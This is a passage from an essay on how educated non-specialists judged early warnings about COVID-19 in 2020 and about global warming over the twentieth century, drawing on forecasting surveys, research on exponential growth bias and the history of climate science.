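With these invented but plausible figures, a 10% chance easily justifies the cheap precautions but not the drastic ones. Alexander goes further and argues that a 10 or 20% chance would have justified quarantines and social distancing. He could reply that waiting also does harm. If cases double every three days, waiting two weeks multiplies them by about 25, and the government may then need a longer closure to save fewer people. Anthony Fauci, then the country's leading infectious disease official, asked KFF Health News how ordinary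 people would have reacted if told to close down the country over three or four cases. The likely public reaction is a fair reason for not closing schools in January, but not for failing to prepare tests and masks.

Even someone who relied on past false alarms would have found it hard to justify putting the probability of a disaster in the United States far below 10%. Over the previous 20 years, Americans had heard warnings about SARS, swine flu, MERS, Ebola, Zika and two strains of bird flu, and none had caused a disaster there. A common rule for estimating a probability from a short record is to add one to the number of disasters and two to the number of outbreaks, then divide the first by the second. With no disasters in seven outbreaks, this gives one in nine, or about 11%. A sceptic could reasonably choose a lower figure by including the many small outbreaks that never made the news,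 but by late January this outbreak was already much larger than those.

The epidemiologist Mark Wilson told KFF Health News that people stop paying attention to anyone who raises false alarms too often. If earlier false alarms halved the number of deaths that testing and stockpiles could prevent, the lowest probability that justified these measures would rise from 1.25% to 2.5%, still well below 10%.

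Alexander's other example is face masks. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had for years advised healthy people against wearing them. He thinks its officials treated a lack of conclusive trials as proof that masks did not work. He would have guessed that there was an 80% chance they helped and, since a mask costs very little, would have recommended them. He also acknowledges that doctors insist on trials because treatments that seemed like common sense have killed patients. The infectious disease specialist Amesh Adalja, however, says the CDC based its advice on research that had found masks ineffective against flu. If so, officials had some evidence, though it was about a different disease.

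Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, did what Alexander recommends. On 6 February she wrote that the virus probably would not become a "nightmare pandemic" but still might, and that nobody knew enough to tell people not to worry. She then advised readers to stock up on food and supplies. Her advice was good even though the outcome she thought less likely happened.

### The same warning about Ebola

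Alexander also praises the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who wrote in February 2020 that people had a civic duty to prepare for the coronavirus. She had given much the same warning about Ebola in 2014. In *Ebola*, she offered "the real reason everyone should panic", citing a CDC projection of a million cases within months and arguing that global institutions were failing and that people did not understand exponential growth. The outbreak ended with about 30,000 cases, nearly all in three West African countries.

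Alexander does not count this warning by Tufekci as a failed prediction, mainly because she was saying that a disaster might happen and that people should prepare for it. He also argues that warnings like hers may have helped to contain the epidemic. This is a fair defence of one warning, but if a warning counts as good whether or not the disaster comes, readers cannot learn from either outcome whether to trust the person who gave it. They would need a long record of stated probabilities. Tufekci's two warnings are too few to judge her by, and neither gave a probability.

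Schneier (2015) argued in *The Risk of Unfounded Ebola Fears* that fear of Ebola put America's health and economy at far greater risk than the virus did. He was right that Ebola killed very few people in the United States, but that does not show that the danger to West Africa was small, or that the world was wrong to spend money on stopping it there.

### Who was right early

Aaronson concluded that he should have listened less to official bodies and more to people who did not mind being laughed at. He named eight, including the economist Robin Hanson, Bill Gates and Yudkowsky. Some were already involved in the subject. The physician Nicholas Christakis studies how diseases and ideas spread through social networks, and Gates's foundation had funded work on pandemics for years.

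Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, replied on his blog, Windows on Theory, that specialists had foreseen this kind of pandemic. In 2019 Fauci had said that he most feared a new respiratory disease that could spread before people felt ill enough to stay in bed. That October the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran an exercise about a fictional coronavirus pandemic, though its *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020) stressed that the exercise was not a prediction. The idea of a pandemic was already familiar to people who worked on epidemics, though it may have sounded strange to a computer scientist or an editor.

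Barak also compared what Imperial College and Hanson tweeted between 1 January and 14 February. The Imperial researchers were tweeting about the virus before 20 January, while Barak found nothing from Hanson until later that month. In early February Hanson correctly saw that the virus would spread widely, but Barak found nothing in his tweets that people could not have learned from specialists. On 14 February Hanson proposed deliberately infecting volunteers in a controlled way. The comparison covers only one specialist group and one outsider, and it ends before the weeks when officials made many of their worst mistakes. Still, it shows that an outsider could have got an early warning from a respected university.

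An outsider looking for specialists in February would have found them on both sides. Adalja began writing about the threat on 20 January. In mid-February, Daily Kos' *There are officially 67,000 cases of COVID-19* reported a Harvard epidemiologist's statement that a pandemic was likely and could infect 40–70% of the world's people. Lucey emailed a warning to journalists, doctors and officials, but says he "just got silence".

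Those who were wrong had mostly relied on the two most similar diseases they knew, SARS and MERS. People with these diseases become contagious only once they have symptoms, so doctors can isolate them before they infect many others. If the new virus had spread the same way, officials could probably have contained it. Adalja instead used a list of features that make a virus dangerous, which he and others had drawn up in 2018. He noticed that the new virus seemed to have most of them. An outsider could have understood this disagreement and asked whether people without symptoms were spreading the virus, but could not have settled the question, because many scientists still doubted the early reports that they were.

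Some specialists also had social reasons for caution. The infectious disease specialist Céline Gounder told KFF Health News that experts hesitated to say COVID-19 was the big pandemic they had long expected "for fear of seeming alarmist".

Another computer scientist, David Karger, objected in a comment that Aaronson had counted the outsiders who were right and left out those who were wrong. Choosing cases by their outcome is a particular problem here because some people warn about everything. Suppose half of the outsiders who comment on epidemics warn about every outbreak, and the other half warn about 80% of the outbreaks that become disasters and 20% of those that don't. Someone who warned about COVID-19 then has a 56% chance of being one of those who always warn. A reader can tell the two groups apart only by looking up what they said about outbreaks that didn't become disasters.

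Aaronson answered, sensibly, that people who were right in detail and for good reasons deserve extra trust, and that those who were wrong should lose some. But he also proposed to adjust his trust a thousand times more than he would after an ordinary mistake, because so much was at stake. High stakes are a good reason to check someone's record carefully, but a higher death toll doesn't make one correct warning better evidence of good judgment.

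### Forecasts of the death toll in April

Individual stories cannot show whether specialists generally judged the pandemic better than other people. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, asked 140 British experts and 2,086 other British adults how bad the pandemic would be by the end of the year. The experts were statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians, epidemiologists and one virologist. Everyone also gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the right answer.

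The table shows the median forecasts. The group most similar to highly educated non-specialists is the people who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test.

| Question about the UK in 2020 | Experts | Most numerate laypeople | All laypeople | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| Infections | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 | About 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections | 9.5 | 30 | 40 | About 11.8 |
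| Share of people whose range included the number of deaths | 36% | 16% | 10% | – |

All three groups expected far too few deaths. They were also much too confident, since about 75% of their ranges should have included the right number and far fewer did. The experts understood the disease better than the numerate laypeople, whose forecast of deaths was almost as close only because two large errors partly cancelled out. These laypeople greatly underestimated how many people the virus would infect and greatly overestimated the share of infected people it would kill.

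The survey came too late to test who recognised the danger early. By April Britain was in lockdown and thousands of people had died, so even the least informed participants knew that the pandemic was serious. The total for the year also depended on what the government did next, which participants could not infer from knowledge of viruses. These experts also volunteered through social media. CIDRAP's *Experts' COVID predictions imperfect but better than public's* quotes Recchia's caution that many people asked for comments or predictions have relevant expertise, but not necessarily the most relevant.

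Experts in modelling infectious diseases did not always do better. Recchia and colleagues describe a survey of 18 of them on 16 and 17 March, who forecast how many cases the United States would report by 29 March. The reported number, 139,061, was higher than the highest figure that 15 of them thought possible. Their combined forecast for American deaths in 2020 was better, with a range of 195,000 to 1.2 million that included the actual toll. Specialists had instead overestimated deaths in the 2014 Ebola epidemic. Only 37% of published forecasts came within 50% of the true number of deaths, and four of the seven "best case" scenarios were still too high.

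### Misjudging exponential growth

Alexander remembers people saying early in 2020 that there was no reason to panic because the United States had only ten cases. If cases double every three days, ten become about 10,000 in a month and 10 million in two months. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people underestimate this kind of growth, an error called exponential growth bias, because they imagine something closer to a straight line.

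Educated people commonly underestimate exponential growth. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, tested 459 Swiss university students who were not studying science or related subjects. Some read that 974 people had a disease and that the number was growing by 26% a day, and had to estimate the number after 30 days without a calculator. The right answer is about 1 million, but the median answer was 15,000. This was much closer to the result of linear growth, since adding 26% of the original 974 each day would give about 8,600 cases. Students who knew that people tend to underestimate exponential growth still did so.

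The wording made a large difference. When other students read that cases doubled every three days, which is the same rate of growth, the median answer rose to 256,000. When the researchers asked how long it would take to reach 1 million cases, the median answer was 30 days, which is correct. Journalists may therefore help readers more by reporting doubling times than by reporting daily percentages.

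In *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020) showed 334 people from 43 countries, most of them graduates, three weeks of real case numbers from an unnamed country. They asked for predictions for the next two weeks and paid extra for accuracy. In the later stages of an outbreak, the median prediction for the final week was 18,000 cases, while the true average was about 56,000. People predicted better when they saw plain numbers instead of a graph, and this benefit did not seem to depend on their education. Those who underestimated growth more also reported taking slightly fewer precautions, but the link was very weak.

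None of these experiments directly compares how well graduates and non-graduates judge an epidemic's growth. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a plan for a research review, says that the bias occurs even among people with advanced education in mathematics. In *Understanding of Numerical Information during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Zamarian, Fürstenberg and colleagues (2021) asked 163 people in Austria and Germany four questions about ideas such as growth rates. The 28 who answered all four correctly had no more years of education than the rest, but did better on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. At least half the participants had 16 years of education or more, so the study could easily have missed a benefit from schooling. Understanding the numbers may not change behaviour much. In *Numeracy and COVID-19*, a survey of 2,032 adults in Britain, the United States and Canada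 in December 2020, more numerate people were no more likely to take the disease seriously or follow health advice.

Explaining exponential growth can change opinions, at least briefly. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked Americans to estimate how many cases their country had had on each of the previous five days. Participants underestimated the growth by 46% on average, and conservatives underestimated it more than liberals. In two further experiments, the researchers either warned people about the mistake or had them work out the future number of cases in three-day steps. Both methods improved the estimates and increased support for social distancing.

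Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated the last of these experiments with 124 German university students in November 2020, after months of news about exponential growth. The students were about as biased as the Americans, and working in steps again helped. Working in steps also increased their support for limits on meeting other people, but not clearly for closing restaurants, wearing masks or teaching partly online. Jäckle and Ettensperger suspect that 10–15% of the American participants answered carelessly, which would have raised the original experiment's average estimates.

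The correct answers in these experiments assume exponential growth, but real epidemics slow down when people change their behaviour or become immune. The German students read that the United States had about 50,000 cases on 25 March 2020, twice as many as three days before, and had to estimate the number on 9 April. The researchers' answer was 1.6 million, which assumes that cases kept doubling every three days, but fewer than 500,000 had been reported by then. Someone who added 25,000 cases every three days would have predicted 175,000, which is also badly wrong but proportionally slightly closer to the reported number. The CDC's projection of more than a million Ebola cases was likewise an estimate of what could happen without further efforts to stop the epidemic.

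## How educated people received early climate warnings

Within three months, it was clear who had been right about COVID-19, but scientists who suspected that burning coal and oil would heat the planet waited most of a century for comparable evidence. For much of that time, educated people did not have to decide whether they agreed. *The Public and Climate Change* (2026), an essay by the physicist and historian Spencer Weart for the American Institute of Physics, traces how the public received the idea, mainly in the United States. Pollsters did not ask about global warming until about 1980, so historians have to infer what people thought before then, mostly from newspapers and magazines.

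### Too small to change the planet

In 1896 the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius proposed that carbon dioxide helps to set the Earth's temperature, and that people might slowly warm the planet by burning coal. An educated reader could have met the theory in Arrhenius's popular book of 1908 or in a 1912 article in *Popular Mechanics*. Arrhenius looked forward to milder weather and bigger harvests, and did not intend the theory as a warning. Other scientists who knew of it found it implausible, and Weart writes in *The Discovery of the Risk of Global Warming* (Physics Today, 1997) that they learned almost nothing of value about global warming for the next half-century.

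In 1938 Guy Callendar, an engineer and amateur meteorologist, presented evidence that the Northern Hemisphere was warming and suggested that CO2 from burning fuel was the cause. Nearly every climate expert rejected his arguments. He later recalled that the idea of human beings influencing something so vast was "very repugnant to some". Most people, including most scientists, believed that what they called the Balance of Nature kept the planet stable whatever people did. The belief had religious roots, and geologists had also come to think that nature works through slow, steady processes.

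The dismissal of early climate warnings is a clear case of the absurdity heuristic, which specialists applied as readily as laypeople did. In 1900 there were about 1.5 billion people, most of them peasants who relied on wood, wind, water and muscle, and no one had seen them do anything like changing the temperature of a planet.

Experience also counted against the theory. In the nineteenth century, American settlers believed that clearing forests had made their winters milder, and promoters told farmers on the Great Plains that "rain follows the plough". Several European governments set up commissions to study whether forests affected rainfall, but the experts contradicted one another. Once weather agencies had enough reliable measurements, they found no steady trend. Given the record of these earlier theories, it was reasonable for a well-read person in 1900 to doubt the next one about human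 influence on the climate.

That base rate came from a world with little industry. Over the twentieth century the population tripled and the average person's use of fossil fuel quadrupled, so emissions rose twelvefold. Hardly anyone expected this, and even Callendar argued that greater efficiency had stopped emissions from growing. People who thought the theory absurd were right about the effect of human industry in their own time, but they underestimated exponential growth, as many people did again in 2020.

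### Objections that deserved an answer

Some scientists had better reasons for doubt than a feeling that people were too insignificant to change the climate. In 1900 the Swedish physicist Knut Ångström reported that changing the amount of CO2 in a tube hardly changed how much heat radiation the gas absorbed. If the CO2 already in the air blocked all the radiation it could, adding more would make no difference. Many scientists also expected the oceans, which hold far more carbon than the air does, to absorb whatever people emitted, and Callendar's temperature records were patchy.

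Researchers answered the first two objections in the 1950s. The physicist Gilbert Plass used better measurements and an early computer to calculate what happens high in the atmosphere, where the air is thin and extra CO2 still has an effect. Heat escapes to space from these upper layers. Adding CO2 raises the height from which heat escapes. The air there is colder and gives off less heat, so the planet warms until the heat leaving balances the sunlight arriving. The oceanographer Roger Revelle and the chemist Hans Suess found that the chemistry of seawater limits how quickly the oceans can take up CO2.

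Sceptics who relied on Ångström's tube experiment, unlike those who relied on the Balance of Nature, could say what evidence would change their minds, and that evidence was available by 1960. In practice the two kinds of doubt were hard to tell apart, because people who believed in the Balance of Nature were less likely to test weak objections. According to AIP, scientists seldom examined the simple arguments against human influence very closely, since these gave the answer they expected.

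### Plausible for the wrong reasons

In the 1950s the idea that people could damage the whole atmosphere stopped sounding absurd, because people had learned that smog could kill thousands in a few days, that governments were trying to make rain, and that nuclear tests spread radioactive dust around the world. Many blamed the tests for any unusual weather. New findings about CO2 had little to do with the change in opinion.

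This made people readier to accept true and false claims alike. In the decade's best-publicised climate theory, the scientists Maurice Ewing and William Donn argued that a melting Arctic Ocean could set off an ice age, perhaps soon. Books claiming that the poles had recently shifted thousands of miles also sold well.

Revelle told Congress in 1957 that rising CO2 might turn Southern California and Texas into deserts, and he made a point of talking to science journalists. Most of their stories were a few paragraphs on the back pages, and some were cheerful. According to one popular account in 1957, there was "every reason for producing as much carbon dioxide as we can manage". Plass predicted in 1959 that the world would warm by about 1.7°C by the end of the century, far more than it did. In 1961 a Weather Bureau expert announced that the world had been cooling since about 1940.

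In 1965 a panel of President Lyndon Johnson's Science Advisory Committee told him that global warming could become a serious national concern. By then the chemist Charles David Keeling had measured the CO2 in the air for several years, and nobody disputed his finding that it was rising steadily. But the panel treated warming briefly, among many environmental problems that seemed more pressing. An educated reader of the report would have known that CO2 was rising, that according to a respectable theory this should warm the planet, and that measured temperatures had fallen slightly. It was sensible to conclude that warming needed more research but that cleaning up polluted rivers should get more money.

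### Warming or an ice age?

In the early 1970s, droughts ruined harvests in several countries, hundreds of thousands of people died in the African Sahel, and food prices reached record levels. American magazines had been publishing about three articles a year on changes in global temperature, and by the middle of the decade they were publishing more than twenty a year. Their readers found some specialists predicting disastrous warming and others predicting disastrous cooling.

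Reid Bryson, a climatologist at the University of Wisconsin, argued that dust and smoke were blocking sunlight and cooling the planet. Nearly every popular article on climate mentioned him. Others expected CO2 to warm the planet. Both effects are real, so the dispute was about which was larger. In 1969 Helmut Landsberg, a leading climatologist, wrote that nobody yet knew. Warming was more likely in the long run, however, because dust and smoke in the lower air settle or wash out within weeks, while much of the CO2 that people emit stays for centuries and accumulates.

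Journalists made the disagreement look more even than it was. In the scientific journals of the 1970s, only a few papers predicted a freeze within a century or two, many more predicted warming, and even more said it was too early to tell. *Business Week* reported in 1976 that the "dominant school" expected cooling, and a year later said CO2 might be the world's biggest environmental problem. Surveying specialists directly would not have helped an outsider much. *The New York Times* reported in early 1978 that a poll of climate scientists had found them evenly split between warming, cooling and no particular change, although the few leading experts had already moved strongly towards warming.

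Many readers understandably but mistakenly concluded that the science was too confused to bother with. Disagreement about whether the world would warm or cool was a good reason not to choose a remedy yet, but it was not a reason to expect the climate to stay the same. Suppose a reader in 1975 thought there was a 25% chance that the world would warm by 2°C, a 25% chance that it would cool by 2°C, and a 50% chance of no change. The average of these forecasts is zero, but they imply a 50% chance of a change large enough to disrupt farming.

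### The case for not sounding alarmed

Many senior scientists disliked the publicity around early climate warnings. *Raising the Alarm* (Henderson, 2014), a doctoral dissertation based on letters and testimony, follows five of them: Landsberg, the biochemist Philip Handler, the physicist S. Fred Singer, and the geophysicists Philip Abelson and Frank Press. They wanted a middle ground between environmentalists who predicted doom and business groups that dismissed every concern. Landsberg, for example, thought it was wise to stay alert but considered alarmism foolish. In practice, the five stressed uncertainty, asked for more research and said little to the public.

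Educated people had good reasons to doubt early climate warnings. In the late 1960s some scientists warned that pollution might kill the marine organisms that help supply the world's oxygen. The chemistry seemed sound, but researchers who measured oxygen levels found no cause for concern. In 1976 Landsberg reviewed two popular books, one by a physicist who predicted a global heat disaster and one by a science writer who predicted an ice age. At least one had to be wrong, and Landsberg worried that people would stop listening to climatologists altogether.

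Restraint also kept a mistaken warning about cooling from prevailing. In 1977 a colleague asked Handler, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, to put Bryson on a new climate board. Handler declined because Bryson had alarmed the public too early and had paid too little attention to CO2. Handler was right about CO2, and if officials had followed Bryson, the most prominent voice of the mid-1970s, they would have prepared for a colder climate.

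But the same standards could lead scientists to silence people who were right. Landsberg spent years attacking the astronomer John Eddy, who had argued that sunspots nearly vanished between 1645 and 1715 and that this might be connected with a cold period on Earth. Landsberg accused him of haste and told a journalist that astronomers should stick to astronomy. Eddy eventually showed that 41 of the 52 sunspot observations Landsberg had cited against him as new were already in Eddy's original paper.

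Moderation is also a poor guide to the truth, because where the middle lies depends on how extreme the views on either side are. Singer, who had promoted the middle ground for a decade, admitted in 1982 that "the middle view is not necessarily the correct one", and that extreme views had more often turned out to be right.

The greatest harm was that outsiders could not tell how worried the specialists were. In June 1977 Frank Press, President Jimmy Carter's science adviser, told senators who wanted climate forecasts for farmers that the science could not yet deliver what they hoped for. In July he sent Carter a memo about the possibility of a "catastrophic climate change" from CO2. He wrote that the hypothesis deserved a response that was neither complacent nor panicky, and he advised more research and more nuclear power but no emergency limits on fossil fuels. Both statements were honest,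 but a senator who heard only the first would not have guessed that Press thought a catastrophe was possible.

James Schlesinger, an economist who advised Carter on energy, replied the next day that the policy implications were "still too uncertain to warrant Presidential involvement". He was a highly educated non-specialist, and his answer was defensible given the state of the science, but it was one-sided. The country was short of oil, and coal was the obvious replacement. Uncertainty about the climate counted as a reason not to limit coal, but nobody treated it as a reason to hesitate before building coal-fired power stations that would run for forty years.

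### From the Charney report to the Senate

In 1979 Press asked the National Academy of Sciences to check the science. A small panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney concluded that doubling the CO2 in the air would eventually warm the world by about 3°C, with a probable range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C. The panel searched for an overlooked effect that would make the warming negligible and found none. It added that the oceans might delay the warming for decades.

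An educated person could now rely on the kind of evidence Goldman recommends, which is that able critics have looked for a flaw and not found one, but few people noticed. By the end of the 1970s journalists were no longer interested, partly because predictions of an ice age had lost credibility and partly because food was getting cheaper. A 1981 survey described in AIP's *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (2025) found that only 38% of American adults had heard or read of the greenhouse effect. Most people had not been thinking about the problem, but they did not find the idea ridiculous, since nearly two-thirds called it at least somewhat serious when pollsters explained it.

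That year Al Gore, then a young congressman, told a hearing that he had first reacted to the subject with disbelief and had been waiting for it to go away. N. Douglas Pewitt, a Department of Energy official, refused to call the matter urgent, saying that he would not engage in alarmism and that nobody was predicting anything within 50 years. Gore asked the climate scientist Stephen Schneider what the right tone would be. According to Henderson, Schneider replied that science could not settle this because the answer depends on how much a person fears the risk compared with the cost of preventing it.

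In 1983 the Environmental Protection Agency reported that warming could be catastrophic and that people would feel its effects within a few years. Days later the National Academy of Sciences published a much calmer assessment, which a *New York Times* writer summarised as "the greenhouse effect is for real but we can live with it". The reports largely agreed that the world would warm but disagreed about how well people would cope. A reader who saw only the headlines could easily think that scientists were still arguing about whether warming would happen.

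On 23 June 1988, a very hot day in Washington during a drought, James Hansen of NASA told a Senate committee he was 99% confident that the greenhouse effect had already begun to change the climate. The organisers had opened the hearing room's windows the night before so that the heat would make an impression, although one hot day is almost no evidence about the climate. Seven months earlier, Hansen had told the same committee that the effect was not yet clearly visible in the temperature record.

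Many climate scientists objected to Hansen's claim that greenhouse warming had already been detected. One modeller, Michael Schlesinger, put the confidence in detection "near zero", while Schneider put it at 80%. Schlesinger also feared that a few cool years would make people stop believing scientists about a real problem. The critics mostly accepted that greenhouse gases would warm the world, but they doubted that anyone could yet distinguish that warming from natural changes in temperature. Hansen was right that the warming had begun, but his critics had a fair case that he was more certain than the data allowed.

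Alan Robock, another modeller, said a further reason for the discomfort was that Hansen was telling Congress "things we are reluctant to say ourselves". Most climate scientists in the 1980s avoided politics because they thought it would damage their credibility. An outsider who took their silence for lack of concern would therefore have been misled. The model of trust in speakers predicts this mistake when specialists lose standing by saying something strange.

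### Economists and natural scientists

Once people accepted that the world would warm, they had to judge how much harm this would do. The economist William Nordhaus asked 19 experts from the natural and social sciences. *Expert opinion on climate change* (Nordhaus, 1994) reported an enormous range in their estimates of economic damage, and an enormous gap between natural scientists and mainstream economists. Schneider later wrote that for extreme warming the natural scientists' estimates were 20 to 30 times as high as the economists'.

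Farming shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose farming makes up 3% of a rich country's income and warming destroys a quarter of the harvest. An economist may calculate a loss of less than 1% of income, and expect farmers to switch crops and traders to import food. An ecologist may answer that food is cheap only because it is plentiful, and that hungry people would pay far more than 3% of their income for it. The ecologist may add that lost forests have no market price.

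Economists know more about how farmers and companies adapt when prices change, but they have no special knowledge of whether a forest or a fishery would survive. The reverse is true of natural scientists. Anyone who estimates the total damage has to judge matters outside their own field, so a well-read editor had no single group of experts to defer to. Averaging the two groups' estimates would not have helped much. The editor would have done better to ask the ecologists what would happen to the harvest and the economists what a country would do about it.

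Economists who study the climate have since become more worried. Skeptical Science's *95% consensus of expert economists* reports that in a 2009 survey, 57% said the United States should cut its emissions whatever other countries did, and another 38% said it should if many or all others did. The Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University surveyed such economists again in 2015, partly because politicians and journalists often portrayed them as less concerned than scientists, and 365 replied. PreventionWeb's *Gauging economic consensus on climate change* reports that the 738 who took part in 2021 were more alarmed than they had been five years earlier. They had a strong consensus that cutting net emissions to zero by mid-century was likely to be worth the cost.

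These surveys don't prove that the economists of 1994 changed their minds. The later surveys covered economists who had published on climate change in leading journals, and people who already worry about the climate are more likely to choose that subject. But the world had also warmed noticeably by then, and economists had far more data on how heat affects crops and workers. The choice of experts matters in practice because Howard and Sylvan (2016) propose using their opinions to set uncertain numbers in the models the American government uses to calculate the cost of carbon emissions.

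### Decades instead of weeks

In early 2020 an official who waited two weeks to respond to Covid could face 25 times as many cases. CO2 in the air rose much more slowly, by only about 4% between the Charney report in 1979 and Hansen's testimony nine years later. An official in 1979 could therefore argue that a few more years of research would do little harm. That argument was not foolish, but officials could repeat it every few years. A lockdown can reduce infections within weeks, whereas much of the CO2 that people emit stays in the air for centuries. About half of the extra CO2 now in the atmosphere has built up since Hansen testified.

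People who dismissed the virus in January 2020 saw full hospitals by April, but someone who dismissed global warming in 1965 could finish a career without embarrassment. The weather often seemed to support them, since the world cooled slightly from about 1940 to the mid-1970s and the winter of 1978–79 was the coldest on record in the United States. Such slow and misleading feedback gives people little chance to learn whose judgment to trust. The slow pace of warming also gave scientists time to answer Ångström's objection, settle the dispute over dust and check one another's models, while specialists in February 2020 had to advise governments before they knew whether people without symptoms could spread the virus.

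Fossil-fuel companies and conservative groups began to campaign against climate warnings around 1980 and spent large sums after 1988. AIP dates clear reporting of the scientific consensus in the American media only to about 2005. The opposition campaigns help to explain why Americans came to divide by party over the climate, but they started too late to explain why educated people ignored Callendar, Revelle or the 1965 panel. Disbelief, genuine uncertainty and a lack of interest were enough to account for that.

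Industry opposition does not always work. In 1974 two scientists warned that gases from spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from skin cancer. The danger was invisible, the mechanism sounded strange, and the chemical industry denied any risk. Yet nearly three-quarters of Americans soon heard of the warning, many stopped buying the cans, and Congress passed restrictions in 1977. Giving up a spray deodorant was easy, and people already feared skin cancer. Acting on warnings about CO2, by contrast, meant giving up coal and oil to prevent a harm that most people expected to fall on their grandchildren.
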